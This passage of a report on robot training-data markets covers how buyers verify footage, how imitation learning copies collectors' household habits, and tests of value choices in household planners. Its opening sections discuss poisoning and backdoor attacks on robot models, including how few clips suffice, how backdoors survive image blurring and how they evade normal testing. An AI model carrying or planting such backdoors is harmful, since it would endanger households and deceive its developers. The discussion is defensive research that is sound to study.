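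Lao Tai says that before robot makers buy new footage, they run software to compare it with what they already own. The software can catch exact copies and many edited ones, but each buyer can search only its own files, so a reseller can sell the same hour of footage to five companies without any of them finding a match. An exchange could compare digital fingerprints from several buyers without showing anyone the videos, but buyers would have to share the cost and reveal something about their collections. The comparison would also have to allow for changes in angle, because two phones strapped together produce slightly different files.

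Guo and colleagues suggest using a harmless backdoor as a watermark, so that a seller could test whether a company's robot had learned from stolen data. In their experiments, the correct watermark ranked first among the candidates 97.3 percent of the time. Buyers have good reason to refuse such a watermark, since they would be paying for a dataset with a hidden behaviour in it.

A buyer can check whether a robot's recorded actions match the video by replaying the joint positions on a simulated copy of the robot and comparing its movements with those on camera. This would probably catch falsified actions, timing errors and badly calibrated joints. It wouldn't catch Huang and colleagues' simulated demonstrations, which had passed an action replay before training, because the robot in them really carries out a task, though not the one in the written instruction. A buyer therefore also needs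 to compare the instruction with the video, and either the buyer or the seller has to pay for the processing.

Head-camera footage has no joint positions to replay, but motion sensor readings can help check it. *HubEgo-100K* includes readings from the phone's motion sensors alongside the video, and Hub Labs' software uses motion and camera signals to remove footage that wasn't recorded with the phone on someone's head. Faking both the video and matching sensor readings takes more work than faking the video alone. The check can't detect whether the wearer has already sold footage of the same chore to someone else.

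Buyers can also limit how much they take from any one source. In *HubEgo-100K*, the largest contributor supplied 0.22 percent of the hours, so at least five contributors would have to work together to poison 1 percent. Such a limit does not stop an attack that needs only 250 clips, because a contributor with 0.22 percent of a million clips supplies 2,200. Limits on suppliers are also hard to meet. A customer who wants 100,000 hours a week and takes no more than 1 percent from each supplier needs 100 suppliers that can each deliver 1,000 hours a week. Yao says a start-up may not manage 1,000 hours in a month.

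Ant Group's robotics unit supervises its suppliers more closely instead. Its chief executive, Zhu Xing, told 彭 that the unit largely stopped buying ready-made data in early 2025. It now specifies what to record, tries difficult tasks itself before passing them to suppliers, and takes delivery continuously rather than in batches. It can then find a fault after the first few hours of data, before a supplier has repeated it for weeks. The buyer must pay for extra staff and place enough orders to make suppliers cooperate.

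Testing the trained robot is the developer's last chance to find a problem. Ordinary tests reveal careless data well, because it makes the robot slow or clumsy, but they often miss backdoors, as the normal success rates in all three experiments suggest. Influence functions can also miss backdoors if the cue never appears during scoring. Developers can add unusual words, objects and starting positions to their tests, but they can't try every combination.

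Cleaning up the robot's camera images doesn't solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues found that when they blurred the images, the attack still succeeded 72.6 percent of the time, and the robot's normal success rate fell from 95.2 to 91 percent. Limits on force and speed that run outside the model are more dependable, because they reduce the harm from any bad movement, whatever caused it. But they slow the robot's work, and they can't stop it from gently putting the wrong object in the wrong place.

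### Tracing a recording without exposing the person who made it

Most of these defences work better if the buyer knows who made a recording, where, and with which device, but those are the details contributors most need to keep private. Hub Labs removed names, locations and device identifiers before releasing *HubEgo-100K*. Outsiders therefore can't check that two contributors are different people, or that a workshop's location in the catalogue is correct, and have to trust Hub Labs.

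A permanent device key that every buyer can see creates the same conflict, because it links a collector's videos just as the contributor codes in *HubEgo-100K* do. A platform could verify the device's signature, remove it, and sign the file again with its own key before the sale. It could also give each buyer a different code for the same collector, so that two companies couldn't combine their files to learn more about that person. But then the companies couldn't easily discover that the collector had sold both of them the same hour of video, unless the platform or an independent auditor compared the codes.

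Someone still has to keep a record of which person each code refers to, so that people can withdraw consent and a developer who finds one poisoned clip can find the others from the same source. A labour agency at the bottom of a long supply chain is a poor choice, because it may have copied the footage itself. An auditor paid jointly by buyers and platforms would have less reason to hide fraud, but its list of thousands of people's homes and workplaces would attract thieves.

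If a collector asks to have their personal details erased, the auditor could delete the name and address but keep a list, without the videos, of which clips came from the same source. A developer could still remove all of that source's recordings if one turned out to be poisoned. The list might count as personal data for as long as anyone could connect it to the collector, so the auditor would need a legal reason to keep it and a date for deleting it.

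## Whose habits and preferences the robots copy

A robot trained on honest, traceable recordings can still do a chore in a way its owner dislikes. Washing up involves choices about where the clean dishes go, which hand opens the cupboard and how fast to work, and imitation learning copies these choices along with the skill. They come partly from the collector and partly from the company that writes the instructions, the reviewer who accepts or rejects the take and the developer who buys the data.

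| Source of preference | What it can decide about washing up | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The collector's habits | Which hand to use, how fast to work, and where dishes go if nobody specifies | Recruit different people |
| The instructions | Whether the job ends at the rack or the cupboard | Rewrite the task list |
| The reviewer's idea of a correct take | Whether slow, one-handed or partly hidden work counts | Change the acceptance rules |
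| The buyer's tasks and tests | Whether to record washing up at all, and what counts as success | Order other tasks and score other results |

When contributors work through a fixed task list in a mock kitchen, their habits affect little beyond grip, path and pace. Habits matter more in a dataset like *HubEgo-100K*, whose contributors follow no script. The buyer's tests matter in both cases, because developers keep the data and models that score well. Shi and colleagues, for example, scored robots on making a sandwich by awarding 0, 0.5 or 1 for each action on a list. Under such a scheme, a robot that made a good sandwich using different actions could lose points.

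### What a paid demonstration reveals

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, but that inference is weak when a platform pays for only some choices. A collector filming chores in a mock kitchen won't use the plates later, so they gain nothing from putting them away and may even lose pay if the cupboard door blocks the camera. People who film at home live with the results, but they also have a reason to do the chore in whichever way passes review.

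Acceptance rules can distort the data even if every collector behaves naturally. Suppose a quarter of the recordings show someone drying the dishes and putting them away, while the rest end with the dishes in the rack. The platform accepts 90 percent of the rack recordings but only 30 percent of the others, because the cupboard hides the hands. Only 10 percent of the accepted recordings then show dishes being put away. A developer who treated the dataset as a survey of household habits would underestimate by more than half how often people dry their dishes and put them away.

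Reviewers also have a technical reason to prefer uniform work. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) treats consistency between attempts as the mark of a good demonstration. By that standard, an operator who switches between the rack and the cupboard supplies worse data than one who always uses the rack.

### From 100 demonstrations to a robot's behaviour

Suppose a developer trains a robot on 1,000 demonstrations of equal length. In 900 of them, the collector leaves the dishes on a rack, and in the other 100, the collector dries the dishes and puts them away. The robot's behavior depends on how the model chooses an action based on its training.

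A model that samples from what it learned puts the dishes away about 10 percent of the time. A model that always picks the likeliest action never does. A model that minimises its average squared error may do neither, because its best single answer is a blend:

$$\hat a = 0.9\,a_{\text{rack}} + 0.1\,a_{\text{cupboard}}$$

If the cupboard is a metre to the right of the rack, the blended target is 10 centimetres to the right of the rack, where there may be nothing to hold a plate.

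Sampling preserves the minority habit but serves neither kind of household well. A family that wants its dishes put away gets that one time in ten. If the robot chose separately for each plate, about 65 percent of ten-plate loads would be split between the rack and the cupboard.

Many recent robot models generate movements by sampling. Diffusion and flow-matching models, for example, start from random numbers and refine them into a movement, so different starting numbers should produce different valid movements. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* by training a standard diffusion model on equal numbers of demonstrations of two ways to do a task, such as picking up a block with the left or the right arm. On three simulated tasks, the trained models used one of the two ways in about 96 to 98 percent of attempts. On a real humanoid robot, the model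 used the same hand every time, both for putting a banana on a plate and for putting a can in a bin.

In one of the simulated tasks, the robot had to push a block around to face the other way. The direction it favored changed from one training run to another, so the demonstrations didn't determine that direction. If a robot always uses the rack, it may be because most collectors did, or it may be an accident of training.

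Zhang and colleagues largely restored the second way by matching each demonstrated movement with similar random numbers during training. The humanoid then used each hand half the time, but its success rate fell from 75 to 60 percent with the banana and from 100 to 90 percent with the can. These drops could be due to chance, because each version had at most 20 attempts.

Other models keep several ways of acting. In *MOSS*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran a standard flow-matching model 1,000 times on a simulated navigation task with four possible routes. It reached the goal 939 times and used each route at least 188 times. *KnowDemo* (2026) reports that a version of the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ used both of the orders it had learned for placing two pieces of fruit.

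The usual benchmarks are a weak test of whether a model keeps minority habits, because they contain few situations with more than one good action. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that models giving a single answer remain competitive on standard simulated tests. A developer could therefore choose a model that drops minority habits without seeing its scores fall.

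### Asking the robot to use the cupboard

An instruction can recover the minority habit if the training data links the words to the behaviour. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe how a model should combine what it sees with what it hears:

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\,P(l \mid a, o)$$

Here $P(a \mid o)$ is how likely action $a$ is given the scene $o$, and $P(l \mid a, o)$ is how well the instruction $l$ fits that action.

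In the dishes example, a robot that goes by the scene alone has a 10 percent probability of using the cupboard. If all 1,000 demonstrations are labeled "do the dishes", training doesn't connect "put them away" with the cupboard, and the probability may stay near 10 percent when someone makes that request. Now suppose 90 percent of the cupboard demonstrations are labeled "put them away", along with 1 percent of the rack demonstrations, by mistake. The request then raises the probability of using the cupboard to about 91 percent. If 10 percent of the rack demonstrations are mislabeled, the probability is only 50 percent. Accurate labels on 100 recordings can therefore improve the robot's response more than hundreds of additional recordings without accurate labels.

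Real models follow instructions less reliably than the formula suggests. Fang and colleagues put three VLAs in familiar simulated scenes and asked them to do tasks that were rare or absent in their final training. The best of them, $\pi_{0.5}$, completed the requested task in 13.2 percent of attempts and did the familiar one instead in 60.9 percent. The team then compared the model's movements with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference, which raised success on the requested tasks to 21.7 percent. A habit with 100 demonstrations should be easier to recover than a task the robot has hardly practised, but the robot would probably still tend towards the familiar action.

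Ma and colleagues tested something closer to the dishes example. They trained simulated robots on 100 demonstrations, only ten of which showed the minority way of doing the task. Their method gives each way its own range of starting numbers, and the robots used the minority way more than 90 percent of the time on request. On real robots, a simpler method that fed the model a label for the desired way sometimes failed completely. With that method, a robot asked to open a drawer in the less favoured of two ways never did so, compared with 75 percent of attempts with the new method. However, developers have to define the possible ways before training, so a household can't select one that they left out.

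Household context can do the same job without a new request each time. In *MEMORA*, Yu, Yuan and Zhang (2026) built software that uses a person's first-person kitchen videos to record where things are, what the person does and which routines recur. One participant's record showed that dirty dishes go into the sink for washing and then onto the countertop. A robot planner with such records could leave this person's clean dishes on the countertop and put someone else's in a cupboard.

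The team tested plans for 18 people using 45 hours of video. On goals that no single earlier episode covered, the memory improved a combined score for step order, correct objects and respect for preferences by up to 16.6 percent over the best alternative. With one of the language models, simpler memory systems did worse on these goals than no memory, probably because they retrieved irrelevant details. In a small demonstration, a humanoid robot used the plans to prepare a drink and a breakfast. It relied on a hand-written controller, so the demonstration tested the plans rather than learned movement.

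### Do collectors' own habits survive training?

We found no direct test in which researchers recorded people with known household habits, trained a robot on the recordings and checked whose habits it kept. The closest evidence is about how operators move. In Mifeng's tests, for example, a robot copied most of its operators' detours, which shows that a robot can pick up an operator's route.

Shi and colleagues examined differences between operators more broadly. They regard the different paths operators take as useful alternatives, but the different speeds at which operators follow them as noise that confuses the model. A version of their model that removed the speed differences performed 15 percent better, about the same improvement as 2.5 times the pretraining data would have brought.

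Differences in speed that developers treat as noise in the data may matter to a household. *TacStyle* (2026) separates a task, such as closing a door, from the style of doing it, and lets users ask the robot to "close gently" or more gently than before. Someone with a sleeping baby might care more about how gently the door closes than about the robot's path to it. If developers average out differences in speed during pretraining, they may have to collect gentle demonstrations again later.

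Handedness would be an easy habit to spot in a trained robot. About 89 percent of people are right-handed, so most first-person video probably shows right-handed work. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vision-language models understand such actions by having them put shuffled images of a simulated household robot at work in the right order, or match a shuffled list of actions to the images. In the image-ordering test, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini mistook 9.38 percent of left-hand changes for right-hand ones, and 4.67 percent of right-hand changes for left-hand ones.

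This is evidence of a right-hand bias in understanding. It doesn't show that a robot built on such a model would prefer its right hand, and the humanoid that used one hand after balanced training is another reason to be cautious about that inference. Wang and colleagues also didn't trace the bias to particular training data. Developers can easily balance handedness by mirroring recordings, as Zhang and colleagues did, but mirrored recordings of scissors or screw threads would teach the wrong movement.

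There is even less evidence on cultural differences. RoboCap-10k's hours were recorded mostly in India and the Philippines, but we can't tell from this which ways of working they capture. *HubEgo-100K* compares datasets by the number of people and places they include, because most datasets report diversity that way. Neither number shows how many ways of doing a chore a dataset contains. Zamani and Ziaeetabar write that datasets with detailed 3D hand positions often have very few participants, which limits the range of hand shapes and handling styles.

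Researchers could test this directly without an enormous budget. They could recruit people who normally leave dishes on a rack and people who normally put them away, record both groups in the same kitchen, and train models on different mixtures of the recordings. They would have to run each model enough times to notice a rare habit. A robot that puts dishes away 10 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of never doing it in 20 attempts, and it takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5 percent. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, because which habit is more common may change from one training run to the next.

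### Which values household planners favour

Some household choices matter more than where a robot puts the plates. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces RobotValues, a test of 8,707 household decisions with 59,612 candidate actions. A vision-language model sees an image and a description of the situation, then chooses what the robot should do next. In the paper's introductory example, a robot finds water on the hallway floor and a woman crying beside it. The robot can clean up the water so that nobody slips, or first ask the woman whether she wants company.

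Language models wrote the situations using World Values Survey profiles of people in 64 countries. For each situation, they proposed 17 actions, each meant to prioritize a different value, and wrote first-person reactions from the people affected. A language model then inferred from these reactions which value each action prioritized. Automated checks removed weak examples, and one researcher reviewed the remaining images by hand.

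Han and colleagues tested ten models used in robotics. When free to choose, the models tended to favour safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines). They chose actions that protected privacy or sensitive information much less often, which is a worrying default for a machine that carries cameras around a home. However, the test doesn't establish how often real households would choose privacy in the same situations, because the reactions it used were language models' guesses at how people would respond.

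The researchers also told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action in 65 to 80 percent of cases when the requested value matched their usual choice, but in only 13 to 25 percent when the two conflicted. In the conflicting cases, six of the ten models did worse than random guessing, which would have scored about 20 percent. Some of these failures occurred because models misjudged which value an action served, but even when they judged this correctly, they failed in at least 70 percent of the conflicting cases.

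Further training on RobotValues raised one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, from 18 to 78 percent in the conflicting cases. But the test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, and the gains on two other value tests were much smaller. All ten models were small by current standards, with at most about eight billion parameters where their names give a size, so the largest models may be easier to steer.

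RobotValues tests the choices a model states, not the movements a robot has learned. A model that picks "close the bathroom door" from a list may run on a robot that can't close doors quietly. The model's preferences probably come mostly from web text and the developer's later training, since robot recordings contain few explicit decisions about privacy. If developers use general models to plan and robot models to move, the people who collect robot data may have more influence on how a robot handles a plate than on whether it enters a room.

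### Adapting the robot to each household

The most direct remedy is to let each household teach its own robot. *PARAssist* (2026) reviews several ways to do this. Users can describe their preferences, demonstrate them or choose between two options. One earlier robot watched a person do their share of a joint task, such as making pizza, and combined its observations with feedback from button presses.

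NVIDIA's GR00T 2 learned new tasks from a handful of demonstrations, so a family could perhaps teach it to use the cupboard in a few minutes. But the family would be replacing a familiar behaviour in a familiar scene, which is where Fang and colleagues found instructions least effective. Families would also have to notice each unwanted habit and bother to correct it.

When two people who share a kitchen disagree about the dishes, a personal memory built from one person's videos will favour that person. The memory also reveals when people eat, what they own and how they spend their day. Yu and colleagues say real use requires at least informed consent, access controls and the ability to inspect and delete the memory. They also caution that routines vary with culture, disability and income in ways their 18 participants don't represent.

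### Paying for missing habits

A developer could instead correct the original data. In the dishes example, 800 more cupboard demonstrations would make the two habits equally common. If each lasted a minute, about 13 hours of extra footage would cost 1,300 to 4,000 yuan at November's Chinese prices for data recorded without a robot. That is cheap for one habit, but a household robot will encounter hundreds, and finding homes where people practise the missing ones may cost more than the footage. The developer could also give each existing cupboard demonstration nine times the weight in training, which would be free but would not add any new kitchens to the data.

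*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) points out that developers often balance datasets by intuition. They also have to decide whether balance means giving each habit an equal share, matching the world's households or matching likely customers, and each choice would produce a different dataset. A company that sells $20,000 robots has a commercial reason to match its likely customers, even if most of its data collectors live in places where few people can buy one.

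More varied footage may not be enough to teach robots less common habits. Footage from an unusual kitchen may help little without the matching robot recordings that Punamiya and colleagues found necessary. The experiments with two hands also suggest that a model can fail to keep a habit even when the dataset is perfectly balanced. Buyers who pay for data showing a minority habit should therefore test whether the robot can perform it.

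### Giving contributors and users a say

Collectors and users could help decide what counts as a correct take. In *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues asked 22 people about robots that coach users on their mental wellbeing. They held three workshops at the University of Cambridge, with visitors to a science festival, women in computer science, and researchers in the history and philosophy of science.

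Participants asked who had been consulted about the robot's design and who could use its data. One worried that a robot would treat everyone as a white Western user, and another suggested training robots on data from different cultures. Participants in the humanities group said they wouldn't use a wellbeing robot if their employer had access to its data, but they were more open to one owned by a healthcare provider.

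The study is about conversation, not chores, and a small group at Cambridge events can't represent the world's households. But it suggests that people care who sets the standard as well as what the standard is. An engineer considered a robot's looks a background concern, while other participants said its cuteness helped them relate to it. A review team of only engineers might miss such preferences.

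For chores, a platform could ask collectors how they normally do a task before it writes the instructions, and let them choose among several acceptable ways to finish it. A label such as "left on rack" or "put away" would record their choice in the training data. This would slow down reviewers and reduce the consistency that some developers want. Collectors also may not be the people who will live with the robot, so a panel of them could still choose a standard that users dislike. Users need a separate say, for example by helping to write the tests a company uses to decide which model to release.

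### Whether later training outweighs the original data

Developers can argue that the collectors' habits don't matter much, because pretraining only teaches a robot how hands and objects move. Post-training on the target robot then sets its behaviour, and the user's instructions come last. On this view, even if 900 collectors used the rack, the owner can just tell the robot to "put the dishes away". The large gain from further training on RobotValues supports the argument, as does GR00T 2's ability to learn from a few demonstrations.

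The argument is strongest for choices that are easy to see and name. But post-training data comes through the same market, with its own task lists and reviewers, so it may replace one set of imposed habits with another. The effects of early training can also persist, as they did when a backdoor largely survived further training on clean data. Ordinary habits may fade faster than a backdoor, but developers can't assume that they will disappear.

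Instructions help only with preferences that users think to express. An owner who opens an empty cupboard will soon tell the robot where the plates belong, but may never notice that it runs the tap while it scrubs. That habit went unchecked because the collectors' task list didn't mention water and the buyer tested only whether the plates were clean.
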